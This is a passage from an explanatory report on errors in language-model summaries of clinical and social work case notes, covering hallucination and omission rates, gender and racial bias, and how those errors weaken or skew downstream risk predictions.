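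Only one of these hospital studies, by Gao and colleagues, measured unsupported content before and after such training, and its evidence is mixed. Software found no match in the notes for 8.7% of the medical concepts in BART's summaries before training and 24.1% afterwards, compared with 44.2% for GPT-4. Some of the increase may be harmless rewording that the software did not recognise. A clinician who rated summaries of 25 notes, without knowing which model wrote them, found those from the trained summariser more consistent with the notes than those from BART before training.

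Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues do not report checking RASPER's summaries for factual accuracy, though they acknowledge that the summaries may leave out relevant information or contain errors. They could compare the summaries written before and after the feedback stage for the same notes. If the later summaries contained more unsupported statements, those statements might explain part of the rise in AUROC from 0.701 to 0.725.

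## What do summaries leave out or get wrong?

Language models leave out much more of a record than they get wrong. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, had small language models rewrite millions of hospital notes. In the sample they checked, the original notes supported 90% of one model's claims, but those claims covered only 59% of the facts in the originals, and 31% when the notes were long. Despite these omissions, the rewritten notes predicted death and readmission about as accurately as the originals.

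### How to count errors and omissions

Fact precision is the share of a summary's claims that the notes support, so every hallucination lowers it. Fact recall is the share of the notes' claims that the summary keeps, so every omission lowers it. To measure them, Liu and colleagues split each text into short claims that state one fact each. Let *N* be the notes, *C*(*N*) the list of claims in the notes and *C*(*S*) the list of claims in the summary. Then

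fact precision = (1 / |*C*(*S*)|) × Σ [*N* ⊨ *c*], summed over the claims *c* in *C*(*S*)

fact recall = (1 / |*C*(*N*)|) × Σ [*C*(*S*) ⊨ *c*], summed over the claims *c* in *C*(*N*)

The vertical bars stand for the number of claims in a list. The square bracket equals 1 if the text before ⊨ fully supports the claim after it, and 0 if not.

Teresa's summary contains nine claims. The notes support six of them, but not the claims that she wants her own housing, that she has multiple sclerosis or that a counsellor supports her, so fact precision is 6/9, or 0.67. Her notes contain about 20 claims, counting her repeated refusal of shelter once. The summary keeps seven: where she stays, her refusal of shelter, her reason, the housing application, the date of the evaluation, the fact that she missed it and the loss of contact. Fact recall is 7/20, or 0.35.

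Both scores count every claim equally, so leaving out Teresa's socks lowers recall as much as leaving out her hospital stay. The scores also depend on how finely the checker splits the text. The instructions that Liu and colleagues used split a sentence about "a dense consolidation in the left lower lobe" of a lung into five claims. A rewrite that mentioned only a consolidation on the left would keep two of the five.

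### Rewriting 4.6 million hospital notes

Liu and colleagues used three small models from 2024 (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters) on notes from the MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV databases. The prompt asked for a paraphrase in high-quality English, not a summary, so ideally the models would have kept every fact. A model asked to condense the notes would normally keep fewer.

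Each model rewrote the notes both whole and in chunks of about 150 words, which the software then joined. The researchers checked the facts in only 25 notes (10 radiology reports and 15 discharge summaries), and only for Llama and Mistral. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, split the texts into claims, and the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each claim had support. The check of the chunk method covered only the five discharge summaries with more than 2,000 words.

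| Model and method | Notes checked | Fact precision | Fact recall | Claims per rewritten note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, whole notes | All 25 | 0.903 | 0.587 | 68 |
| Llama, whole notes | 5 long | 0.904 | 0.309 | 101 |
| Llama, chunks | 5 long | 0.868 | 0.794 | 297 |
| Mistral, whole notes | All 25 | 0.972 | 0.812 | 105 |
| Mistral, whole notes | 5 long | 0.959 | 0.719 | 186 |
| Mistral, chunks | 5 long | 0.938 | 0.779 | 251 |

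With long notes, Llama lost more than two-thirds of the facts, while its precision stayed the same. The software allowed up to 8,000 tokens of output for a note of 2,000 to 4,000 words, so a limit on output length does not explain the loss. Llama also lost facts in the 20 shorter notes, where the averages imply that it kept only about 66%.

Mistral is about the same size as Llama but kept 72% of the facts in the long notes. An agency that has to run a small model on its own machines could therefore gain a lot by testing several. But five notes are too few to rank the two models reliably, because one unusual discharge summary could shift the averages.

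Processing long notes in chunks raised Llama's recall from 0.31 to 0.79, probably because a model is less likely to skip material in a 150-word passage. But it lowered precision, because each chunk lacks the context in the others. A model that saw only Teresa's entry for 8 May, "Missed eval", might guess that the team had planned a housing evaluation. The entry for 23 April, which mentions a psychiatric evaluation, would be in another chunk. Liu and colleagues found many errors of this kind, in which the model filled a gap with something plausible.

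Llama produced about 10 unsupported claims per long note when it summarized notes whole and about 39 when it summarized them in chunks. Its precision fell only from 0.904 to 0.868 because it also produced far more supported claims. Some of the extra claims may be padding, since Llama turned chunks of about 150 words into passages averaging 206. Mistral's passages averaged 160 words, and its unsupported claims rose only from about 8 to 16 per note.

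In a separate check, software that recognises medical terms compared 6,000 original notes with the rewritten versions. The terms the models most often left out included those for mental processes, medical devices and spaces in the body, while the terms they added tended to be more general. Losing terms for mental processes would matter most in psychiatric records. However, the software may have counted some harmless rewording as a loss.

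### Why predictions held up with so much missing

Liu and colleagues then trained BERT-style models on the original notes and on each rewritten version. The models processed long notes in overlapping sections instead of truncating them. The four tasks were to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, the patient's payment group (one of 369 categories used in hospital billing) and diagnosis codes (from 7,942 possible codes).

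| Text | Death, AUROC | Readmission, AUROC | Payment group, accuracy | Diagnosis codes, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original notes (95% interval) | 0.858–0.888 | 0.566–0.688 | 0.308–0.321 | 0.562–0.566 |
| Llama, whole notes | 0.874 | 0.602 | 0.306 | 0.458 |
| Mistral, whole notes | 0.879 | 0.637 | 0.315 | 0.522 |
| Qwen, whole notes | 0.861 | 0.564 | 0.299 | 0.452 |
| Llama, chunks | 0.874 | 0.654 | 0.305 | 0.539 |
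| Mistral, chunks | 0.881 | 0.643 | 0.309 | 0.549 |
| Qwen, chunks | 0.868 | 0.618 | 0.293 | 0.519 |

Predictions of death were as good from the rewritten notes as from the originals, and predictions of readmission and payment group were mostly similar. Diagnosis coding was clearly worse. F1 fell by 4 to 11 percentage points (the paper gives 4–10%) when the models rewrote whole notes, and by 1.5 to 4.5 points when they worked in chunks.

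The difference probably depends on how many parts of a note point to the answer. Notes on a patient close to death may mention a ventilator, several powerful drugs and a difficult talk with the family. A summary that omits two of these facts still shows that the patient is very ill. A diagnosis code may depend on a single phrase, such as "history of gout", and if the summary omits that phrase, nothing else in it can replace it. A summary can therefore omit a lot and still support good predictions, but only when the record signals the outcome repeatedly. Predicting housing may be more like diagnosis coding if housing depends mainly on a signed application, which may appear in one short entry.

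The study found no clear loss in predicting readmission, but it can't rule out a moderate one. The original notes gave an AUROC of only about 0.63, so there was little signal to lose, and the interval around it is wide. With Qwen's rewritten notes, AUROC was 0.564, just below that interval. Qwen's versions also gave slightly lower accuracy for payment groups.

The low recall and the steady predictions also come from partly different texts. The notes used to predict death included nursing notes and radiology reports from early in the stay. Many of these are short, so the models probably kept more of their content than they did with long discharge summaries. The readmission test used only discharge summaries, so its notes are more like those in the fact check.

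Liu and colleagues tried five other prompts, ranging from a request for minimal changes to a request for simpler English. These changed the wording of the notes a great deal but hardly changed the predictions. The researchers also had the models rewrite their own output five times in a row. Readmission predictions stayed stable while diagnosis coding got steadily worse, so each round seems to have removed more detail.

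Adding Mistral's rewritten notes to the original training notes raised F1 from 0.036 to 0.104 for 391 codes that each appeared only ten times in the data. The test still used original notes, so the rewritten notes did not have to contain every fact.

The researchers found no significant change in fairness when they compared predictions of death and readmission for patients over and under 50, women and men, and white and non-white patients. They measured fairness by statistical parity and by the average absolute odds difference, which averages the gaps between two groups in their true positive and false positive rates. Both figures are averages over age, gender and ethnicity, so a change affecting only one group could be hard to see. The study also did not test whether the models left out more facts about some groups than others.

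All these results come from small models. Liu and colleagues repeated the prediction tests with two somewhat larger models, Gemma 2 and Mixtral, and found similar scores, but they did not check the facts in those models' summaries. Leading models in 2026 are far more capable and handle long texts better, so their summaries would probably leave out less.

### How the style of notes leads to mistakes

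One of the researchers, who has a background in medical informatics, examined a sample of the errors. The paper prints 20 claims that the automatic check had marked as unsupported. Two of them were correct, so the check may have made precision look slightly too low. Of the other 18, nine misread the context, three confused times, three gave wrong measurements and three were fabricated.

Notes are easy to misread because clinicians leave out words that a colleague can supply. One model took the heading "Surgery Discharge" to mean that the patient had surgery on the day of discharge. Another claim wrongly named an occupational therapist, rather than a physical therapist, as the person who cleared a patient to leave. In a third case, a scan that probably showed a stroke was described as having "confirmed" it. In a fourth, a patient with low blood sugar told staff that he had no symptoms, and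 the model presented this as a medical fact, although the note recorded some symptoms. Social workers' notes contain a lot of reported speech, so this last kind of error could be common in summaries of them.

Summaries mix up times because a long note can contain the same measurement on several dates, as well as events from years earlier. The models gave a pulse and a urine output as the most recent when the note contained later values. They also described a current smoker as a former one. Copied text could make such errors more likely, because an old fact can reappear under a new date.

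Measurement errors often come from shorthand. Clinicians may write vital signs as a row of unlabeled numbers because colleagues know the usual order. One claim gave a patient's breathing rate as 142 breaths a minute, but 142 was part of the blood pressure. Another gave the blood pressure as 18/97, where 18 was the breathing rate and 97 was close to the patient's oxygen level of 96%. A nurse would notice at once that these values are implausible, but an automated pipeline may not check them.

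Software that replaces private information with markers caused some of the mistakes. A model wrote that a patient had one or two drinks a day, but in the database that number was inside a marker, probably because the software had mistaken a range of drinks for a date. Liu and colleagues replaced such markers with blanks before the model rewrote the text, so the model seems to have filled in a number it could not see. It also named one patient "Mr. John Doe", although the databases contain no real names.

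Other fabrications started from a real word in the note. One patient with anaemia had a test of how well the blood binds iron, and the rewritten note stated that the patient took iron supplements. Many patients with anaemia do take them, but the original note recorded no such treatment. A model can draw on general medical knowledge to add something that is usually true of similar patients.

### Choosing the relevant notes in child welfare

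Summarising case notes requires judging which details are relevant and which can be left out. Moon and colleagues tested this skill at the Canadian child welfare agency, where staff agree a service plan with each family. The plan sets out activities, such as learning to control anger, and later notes should show whether the family is making progress on them.

The local model, Llama 3.1 8B, seemed useful for tracing broad themes. The researchers grouped the content of the notes into ten themes, including school, housing, custody and mental health, and asked the model which ones each note mentioned. The results showed that work on the plan's activities increased towards the end of short cases, and that new problems such as substance use or criminal charges gradually displaced the original goals in the longest cases. But two of the researchers only spot-checked the theme labels, so the study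 gives no error rate for them.

The model was much less reliable at picking out notes that showed progress on a family's activities. It agreed less with a researcher's labels in long cases than in short ones. Agreement recovered only slightly in cases of more than a year, where kappa was 0.47. The published error rates imply that about a fifth of the notes it selected in the shortest cases were irrelevant, compared with about a third in the longest.

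Many errors came from terms with a specific meaning in social work. If a plan called for a family to strengthen its "support system", the model accepted notes about almost any kind of support. It also failed to recognise a "Form 1", which doctors in Ontario use to order a psychiatric assessment, as a sign of mental health treatment.

Some disagreements had no clear answer. One plan asked the agency to refer separated parents to a mediator, but the parents argued so much that the caseworker reluctantly acted as the mediator and arranged their visits with the children. Frontline staff might count this as progress, while managers might not, since mediation was not the caseworker's job. A researcher had to ask colleagues at the agency about such notes. The kappa scores therefore reflect unclear goals as well as the model's mistakes.

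The plans also went out of date. A father's plan might include an activity to improve his relationship with his child, but if a court then put him under house arrest, he could not visit. Notes about the arrest would be essential to the case, but a summariser instructed to report progress on the plan could omit them and still follow its instructions, because they would be irrelevant to the activity.

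Moon and colleagues compared the model's final judgements with the researcher's labels but did not check the summaries the model wrote first. An error could mean that the summary left out a relevant fact or that the model misjudged a fact the summary included.

### Why published error rates differ so much

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for reporting such studies. The rates vary partly because the models and records differ, and partly because researchers divide the number of errors by different totals. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, only two of which tested a model on data from another institution and only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

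The lowest rate comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments on sets of 25 consultations, mostly mock appointments with a family doctor. In most of the experiments, GPT-4, a large model from 2023, wrote a clinical note from a transcript of each consultation. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) contained clinically relevant information missing from the note.

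These rates are much lower than the 41% of facts that Llama left out, but they were measured differently. They are shares of all the sentences in a consultation transcript, including greetings and small talk, which can never count as omissions. Liu and colleagues also counted every missing fact, important or not, so Llama's rate would have been lower if doctors had counted only relevant omissions.

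The same results look worse when errors are counted per note. The notes in the GPT-4 study had about 29 sentences each, so hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences amount to about 0.42 per note. If these were spread randomly, about a third of the notes would contain at least one. The newsletter AI Health Pulse describes a study led by the University of California, San Francisco, that counted whole summaries of emergency visits and found hallucinations in 42% of them. That is not far from a third, although 42% sounds much worse than 1.47%.

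| Study | Hallucinations | Omissions | What the percentages count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Llama, whole notes | 9.7% | 41.3% | Unsupported claims in the rewritten note; lost claims from the original |
| Liu and colleagues, Mistral, whole notes | 2.8% | 18.8% | The same |
| Asgari and colleagues | 1.47% | 3.45% | Sentences in the new note; sentences in the transcript |
| Emergency summaries, in AI Health Pulse | 42% | 47% | Summaries with at least one error of that kind |

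At 105 claims per note, Mistral's 2.8% rate means about three unsupported claims in every note. This helps to explain why the clinical AI firm Mendel found at least one hallucination in almost every summary of patient records by GPT-4o or Llama 3, as the medical news site MDedge reported in 2024. Some summaries listed "no known drug allergies" for patients who had drug allergies.

A reversed fact like this can do more harm than an invented detail. In the GPT-4 study, 43% of the hallucinations were fabrications and 30% were reversed facts. Doctors judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, compared with 17% of the omissions. But omissions were so much more common that they produced more serious errors, 286 compared with 84.

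Unlike the predictions in the rephrasing study, these error counts changed sharply with the prompt. One revision instructed GPT-4 to include important negative findings, preserve quantities and mark a problem's status as "unknown" where the transcript did not give it. Across 25 notes, serious omissions fell from 24 to 10 and serious hallucinations from four to one. Adding a step can also add errors, even when the step is meant to keep the facts in order. When another version had GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing the note, serious hallucinations rose from four to 25 and serious omissions from 24 to 47.

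The overall rate of 1.47% combines results from good and bad prompts, so it does not describe any one system. The experiments also included one in which clinicians wrote the notes, and those notes had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions. The best prompt produced no serious omissions in 25 notes. However, Asgari and colleagues had improved their prompts on the same consultations, so that prompt might do worse on new ones. Even without that problem, zero in 25 is compatible with a serious omission in about one note in nine. All of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company whose product writes clinical notes.

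### Errors in AI-written social work records

Evidence from social work shows what kinds of errors occur in practice, but not how often. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied tools that record a conversation and turn it into an official document. It interviewed 39 people in England and Scotland, most of them social workers who used the tools. Its researcher Oliver Bruff described the findings in the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

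One social worker found that a draft record described signs of suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned in the conversation, and deleted the passage before the record entered the council's system. Other workers found misspelt names or the names of the wrong people. Some drafts included details about the weather or a family's pets when the important matter was that the parents' arguments were distressing a child. Every claim in such a draft could be true, which would make its fact precision perfect. Fact recall might not reveal the problem either, because it counts the pets and the arguments equally.

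Errors of tone are harder still to measure. One social worker called a tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it. Parker (2026) adds in *Scribe and prejudice?* that a social worker may find a small but persistent gender bias in summaries harder to notice than a false statement. Durham University reports a similar concern from Ostherr, Engebretsen and Woods, who study AI tools in medicine. They argue that these tools can leave out patients' emotions, uncertainty and social circumstances by favouring standard medical content.

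Parker notes that the institute's interviews covered 17 local authorities. Social workers spent anywhere from a few minutes to hours checking a draft. None of the interviewees thought errors remained in their own records, but some had seen possible AI errors in their colleagues' records. Councils had mostly measured the time the tools saved, so nobody could give an error rate. Nobody could compare the tools either, because no independent evaluation had done so.

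Some managers believe the tools have improved their records. At the same webinar, Stephen Morgan, who directs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, reported that case records had become more detailed and accurate. Staff there have to edit every draft before saving it. Morgan gave no measurements of accuracy, but his claim is plausible because overworked staff also forget details and write incomplete notes. The fair comparison is with the records the same workers would have written without the tool.

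Similar errors have reached medical records. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found wrong drug names and diagnoses in notes by AI tools. In *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, Gefen (2026) describes a patient who agreed to AI transcription and then found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter.

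These tools summarise conversations rather than case notes, but their output becomes part of the notes that a later summariser reads. If the false mention of suicidal thoughts had stayed in the record, repeating it would not have lowered a summary's fact precision, because that measure compares the summary with the notes, not with what happened.

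## How does an error in a summary change the prediction, and for whom?

A summary can omit a high-risk client's risk factors or add false ones for an ordinary client. Both errors make the two kinds of client look more alike, which pulls the model's scores towards the average. Predictions are less accurate for a group if the summariser misses more of its risk factors. Researchers have found that some language tools handle notes about women and Black families differently, but few studies have tested whether those differences affect predictions, and their results are mixed.

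### How errors weaken a risk factor

Suppose an outreach charity wants to predict which of its north team's 1,000 clients will need emergency hospital care in the next year. One client in five has recently been in hospital, and 40% of those clients will need emergency care, compared with 10% of the rest. With perfect summaries, a predictor could separate the clients who have recently been in hospital from the rest without error.

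Suppose 200 of 1,000 clients had a hospital stay, and 40% of them will need emergency care, compared with 10% of the other 800. The summariser mentions a stay for 70% of the clients who had one and, by mistake, for 5% of those who did not. That makes 140 correct mentions and 40 false ones. Of the 180 clients with a mention, 60 will need emergency care (56 with a correct mention and four with a false one), or 33.3%. Of the 820 clients without a mention, 100 will need it (24 of the 60 whose stay the summariser left out and 76 of the 760 who had no stay), or 12.2%. The summariser's errors have therefore reduced the difference between the two groups' rates from 30 percentage points to 21.

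If *F* is the risk factor and *M* is a mention of it, the general rule is

observed contrast = true contrast × [P(*F* | *M*) − P(*F* | no *M*)]

The bracketed term is how often the factor is present when the summary mentions it, minus how often it is present when the summary does not. Here it is 0.778 − 0.073, or about 0.70, so about 70% of the contrast remains.

Teresa would be one of the 60 clients whose summaries omit a hospital stay, because hers left out her stay in May. Her predicted risk would be 12.2%, although clients with her history have a risk of 40%.

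The charity's south team also has 1,000 clients, with the same needs. But the summariser mentions only 40% of their hospital stays, perhaps because the south team's workers write shorter notes. It makes false mentions at the same 5% rate.

| | Perfect summaries | North team (70% of stays mentioned) | South team (40% of stays mentioned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients with a mention | 200 | 180 | 120 |
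| Outcome rate with a mention | 40.0% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| Outcome rate without a mention | 10.0% | 12.2% | 14.1% |
| Contrast in percentage points | 30.0 | 21.1 | 15.9 |
| Share of clients needing emergency care who have a mention | 50.0% | 37.5% | 22.5% |
| AUROC | 0.679 | 0.616 | 0.563 |

False mentions do more damage when a risk factor is rare. If only 2% of clients had been in hospital, a summariser that omitted 30% of the stays but made no false mentions would leave the contrast almost intact, at 29.8 points. A summariser that caught every stay but made false mentions for 5% of other clients would cut it to 8.7 points, because every 1,000 clients would produce 49 false mentions and only 20 true ones. Omissions would still hurt the few clients whose stays were left out, but false mentions would make the factor far less useful for everyone.

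### How one group can lose out

If the charity trains one predictor on both teams' summaries, without the client's team as an input, it predicts a risk of 32.0% for clients whose summaries contain a mention and 13.2% for the rest. The average predicted risk is 16.6% for the north team and 15.4% for the south team, against a true rate of 16% for both. A manager who compared only the averages would see little wrong. But if the charity helped everyone whose summary contains a mention, it would reach 37.5% of the north team's clients who will need emergency care and only 22.5% of the south team's.

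Adding the client's team to the structured record would make the scores correct for each team, but it could make the allocation of places more unequal. Clients whose summaries mention a hospital stay would score 33.3% in the north team and 30.0% in the south team. If the charity had 180 places, all would go to north team clients. The predictor cannot recover the hospital stays that the south team's summaries omit, so it can only learn to give a mention in those summaries less weight.

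*The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) studies this problem in structured data. Its example is a US agency that has health records for people on public insurance but not for people with private insurance. A zero can then mean either that someone received no treatment or that the agency has no record of the treatment. A summary that doesn't mention a hospital stay is ambiguous in the same way.

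When the true values have the same distribution in both groups, a linear model provably gives less weight to a factor as more of its values go missing, and more weight to other columns correlated with it. The group with more missing values usually ends up with fewer people above a high cut-off. The opposite can happen when two risk factors rarely occur together, because hiding one can spread the predictions out and push more people above the cut-off.

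To test this on real data, Akpinar and colleagues replaced between 10% and 90% of one group's values in a column with zeros. In census data from California, hiding women's education or working hours in this way reduced women's share of the people with the highest predicted incomes, and the same was true for men. Hiding earlier convictions had the same effect in a dataset on reoffending. The researchers generated the outcomes in these tests from a linear formula fitted to the data, so the outcomes match the theory more closely than most real ones would.

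Dropping the unreliable factor didn't always help. Without working hours, the model predicted high incomes for too many women, because women in the data worked fewer hours on average and the model could no longer account for this. A charity that removed hospital stays from its summaries might likewise replace one disparity with another.

### What happens when the summariser changes

A predictor is calibrated if its scores match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 30% of clients with a score of 30% have the outcome. A predictor trained on faulty summaries can still be calibrated if later summaries are faulty in the same way. The north team's predictor would learn to give clients with a mention a score of 33.3%, which is the correct rate for them, although its scores would be less informative than they could be.

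A predictor trained on clean data, such as hospital stays that staff had checked by hand, would learn scores of 40% for clients with a mention and 10% for those without. With the north team's summaries, it would overestimate the risk for clients with a mention and underestimate it for the others. These errors would nearly cancel out in the total, since it would predict 154 cases of emergency care and 160 would occur. For the south team, it would predict only 136. AUROC would not reveal the problem, because the predictor would still rank clients with a mention above those without one.

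Similarly, a zero-shot predictor has no data on how often this summariser omits or invents a hospital stay, so it has no basis for treating a mention of one as only 78% reliable.

Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, simulated the general problem. They compared models that used the same rough measurement in development and afterwards with models whose measurement later became rougher or more precise. They found that a change in measurement could distort the scores so badly that a model was no longer useful in the clinic. One of their examples is a hospital replacing its blood glucose monitors with another manufacturer's, which read slightly higher or lower. Similarly, if a new summariser described every client's needs as slightly more urgent, the ranking of clients might not change, but all their scores would.

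Better summaries can cause the same problem. Suppose the charity switches to a summariser that mentions 95% of hospital stays and falsely mentions one for only 1% of other clients. The north team's AUROC rises from 0.616 to 0.668. The outcome rate among clients with a mention is now 38.8%, but the old predictor still gives them a score of 33.3%. If staff contact clients who score above 35%, they will contact nobody, even though the risk for clients with a mention is now above that threshold. The charity would need to retrain the predictor or adjust its scores.

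Asgari and colleagues more than halved serious omissions just by revising a prompt, without using a new model. A developer who did the same but didn't retrain the predictor on the new summaries could make its scores less accurate.

Akpinar and colleagues show that a predictor with the right weights can be less fair. Using the reoffending data, they trained one version of the model only on people with at least one recorded conviction. This recovered the true weight of earlier convictions but widened the disparity between groups. Some convictions were still missing when the model made its predictions, and this version had not learned to compensate by relying on other columns.

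The worked example assumes that the summariser's errors depend only on whether a client was in hospital, which may not hold in practice. Luijken and colleagues point out that once a model is in use, doctors may measure its predictors more carefully in patients they already suspect are at risk. An outreach worker who is worried about a client might likewise write a fuller note, which gives the summariser more to mention. If the worry is well founded, a mention could predict the outcome better than the example suggests.

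An organisation can estimate how much a new summariser would harm its predictions before switching to it. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022) propose a method for cases where a model's developers expect a predictor to be measured differently in practice, in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*. They illustrate it by predicting the six-year risk of type 2 diabetes when clinics measure body mass index in different ways. A charity could run the old and new summarisers on the same past notes and compare the model's scores from each set of summaries with the known outcomes.

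### When summaries become part of the record

Summaries can also change the notes that later models read. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested this with the records of 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III. They had a language model summarize the earlier notes, then inserted the summaries at random points so that they made up between 5% and 50% of each record. Seven models then read the records and wrote the section of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. For comparison, the researchers inserted the same amount of text copied from earlier notes or standard template wording.

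Inserting AI summaries into a record made later summaries of it slightly worse, while inserting copied or template text mostly did not. When inserted text made up a quarter of the record, the later summaries' word overlap with the clinician's own account was 0.66 to 1.13 percentage points lower with AI summaries than with copied text, depending on which model read the record. When it made up half, another model rated the accuracy of the main reading model's output 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale with AI summaries than with copied snippets. The researchers call the effect modest, at about half the normal variation between runs, but it appeared with all seven reading models.

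The inserted AI summaries seem to have changed which details the readers included in later summaries. AI wording was not the cause, since the later summaries hardly changed when a model reworded the copied notes but kept their content. When a quarter of the record was AI text, the main reader wrote longer summaries, with about four more claims each. The share of claims that matched the clinician's account fell by 3.7 points, but the share that contradicted it barely changed. The evaluator compared claims with the clinician's account instead of the full notes, so a true detail that the clinician had left out counted against the summary. Much of the decline may therefore come from extra true details, which would affect a prediction less than false statements would.

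A second experiment tested whether a small distortion would spread. The researchers chose a diagnosis they could not find in a patient's record and had a model add it to one passage as an unconfirmed possibility. In a control version of the record, the model reworded the same passage without adding the diagnosis. The main model used to read the records, a version of Google's Gemma 4, repeated the planted diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when that diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness and in 16.1% when it rarely does. The difference was not statistically significant.

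The five other models in this experiment repeated related planted diagnoses at rates of 5.8% to 31.2%, and unrelated ones at rates of 2.5% to 23.9%. The two models with the best accuracy ratings repeated planted diagnoses most often, and the model with the worst rating repeated them least. This may be because a more capable model picks up more of what is in the record, whether or not it is true. Choosing a more capable summariser may therefore reduce omissions but pass on more of the mistakes already in the notes.

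The readers almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, as their instructions required, so fact precision would not reveal the error. Standard quality scores also did not detectably change, because one extra phrase has little effect on the rating of a whole document.

A clinician reviewed 24 of the planted diagnoses and judged only 14 to be unsupported and most of the others to be reasonable given the record. Seven of the 14 had reappeared in the summary, and the clinician thought five of those seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or changes in care. Because the researchers chose a sample in which half the diagnoses had reappeared, seven in 14 is not an estimate of how often unsupported diagnoses reappear.

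The study's task was to describe a hospital stay rather than predict an outcome, so the results don't show how far a planted diagnosis would move a risk score. The worked example gives a rough idea. Suppose AI tools had added a false hospital stay to the notes of 10% of the north team's clients who had not been in hospital, and the summariser repeated a quarter of these errors. The rate of false mentions might rise from 5% to 7.5%, which would reduce the contrast from 21.1 to 18.8 points. The average loss is small, but 20 more clients would get the wrong score.

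Repeated rounds could make this worse if later tools copied the same error into new notes. Liu and colleagues tested only one round, on records that predate AI documentation. They also cite earlier work in which repeated text in notes written by people changed the data enough to make trained predictors less accurate.

### Do summaries describe women's needs less seriously?

In the worked example, the summariser missed more of the south team's hospital stays. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) looked for a similar difference between women and men. The study used social workers' descriptions of the care needs of 617 older people in London, at 200 to 500 words each. Rickman used Llama 3 to make a second version of each with the person's gender changed, and kept only pairs with matching sentence and word counts. Four models then summarised both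 versions at six length settings. Any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the summariser, because the needs were identical.

Llama 3 showed no significant difference between women and men on any measure. Gemma, a small Google model from 2024, showed the largest differences. BART and T5, two models from 2019, fell in between. The table shows how often some terms appeared in Gemma's 3,702 summaries for each gender.

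| Term in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |

Gemma tended to describe men's needs directly and women's more vaguely. One man's summary listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the summary for a woman with identical notes referred to "subsequent health complications". In another pair, the man was "unable to access the community", while the woman could manage her daily activities "despite her mobility issues and memory problems". A model given these summaries could easily predict that the man needed more care.

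The differences came mainly from omissions. Rickman searched the summaries from all four models for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had invented a diagnosis. The search could not detect other kinds of false statement, such as a claim that someone manages well. But much of the vaguer wording about women was true. "Health complications" accurately describes delirium and a chest infection, so fact precision would not reflect the lost detail.

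On average, Gemma's bias was far smaller than the gap between the north and south teams. Its summaries averaged about 3.9 physical health terms for women and 4.1 for men, and mental health terms were about 8% more common for men. If mentions of hospital stays differed by that much, the summariser might mention 70% of men's stays and 65% of women's. Among clients who needed emergency care, 37.5% of men and 35.0% of women would then have summaries that mentioned a hospital stay. A gap of that size would be hard to detect in a small charity but could affect many people in a national system.

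An average can also hide large errors in individual cases. BART's summary for one woman said that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", but its summary for a man with the same notes left this out. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, too few for the difference to be statistically significant. T5 described a man as reluctant to accept a skin cream, but described a woman with the same notes as "verbally and physically abusive". A single phrase like that could change someone's score even if the model is not biased on average.

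Some of these contrasts are due to chance, because a model's summaries of the same description vary from run to run. Rickman reduced the effect of chance by generating several summaries of each description. The same overall pattern appeared in about 400 synthetic records. The study excluded longer descriptions and any that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific conditions, where differences might be larger or sometimes appropriate. Llama 3's good result may not carry over to other text, since Rickman cites a study that found more gender bias in the model's summaries of Wikipedia content.

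*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports that 15 of 16 studies found some gender bias. But the tasks varied and included writing recommendation letters, where GPT-3.5 used more words associated with assertiveness and achievement for men. Studies that find no bias may also be less likely to be published.

Rickman did not give the summaries to a predictor or ask care managers to act on them. If a predictor did use them, the structured record might supply the diagnoses that Gemma left out. It would usually also include the person's gender, so the predictor could learn that vague wording about a woman often means she has serious needs. As with the south team, this would correct the average score but could not show which women had delirium.

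A person's gender or loaded wording may also change a prediction, even when the summary is accurate. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) lists audits in which language models decided how urgently emergency patients needed care. In one, switching only the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model, though some of those changes may be random variation between runs. In another, stigmatising language led models to recommend less aggressive treatment. In a third, mentions of homelessness, substance use or psychiatric history changed patients' priority in harmful ways, while race, language and insurance did not. Outreach notes contain many such mentions, so including one in a summary could change the prediction even when it is true.

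### Racial bias in child protection notes

Field, Coston and colleagues (2023) report a larger test, with real notes and outcomes, in *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services*. They studied 3.1 million notes from one US county, testing tools that find information in notes and a model that predicts whether a child will be removed from home. None of these tools wrote summaries, but a summariser also has to identify who is involved and what their problems are.

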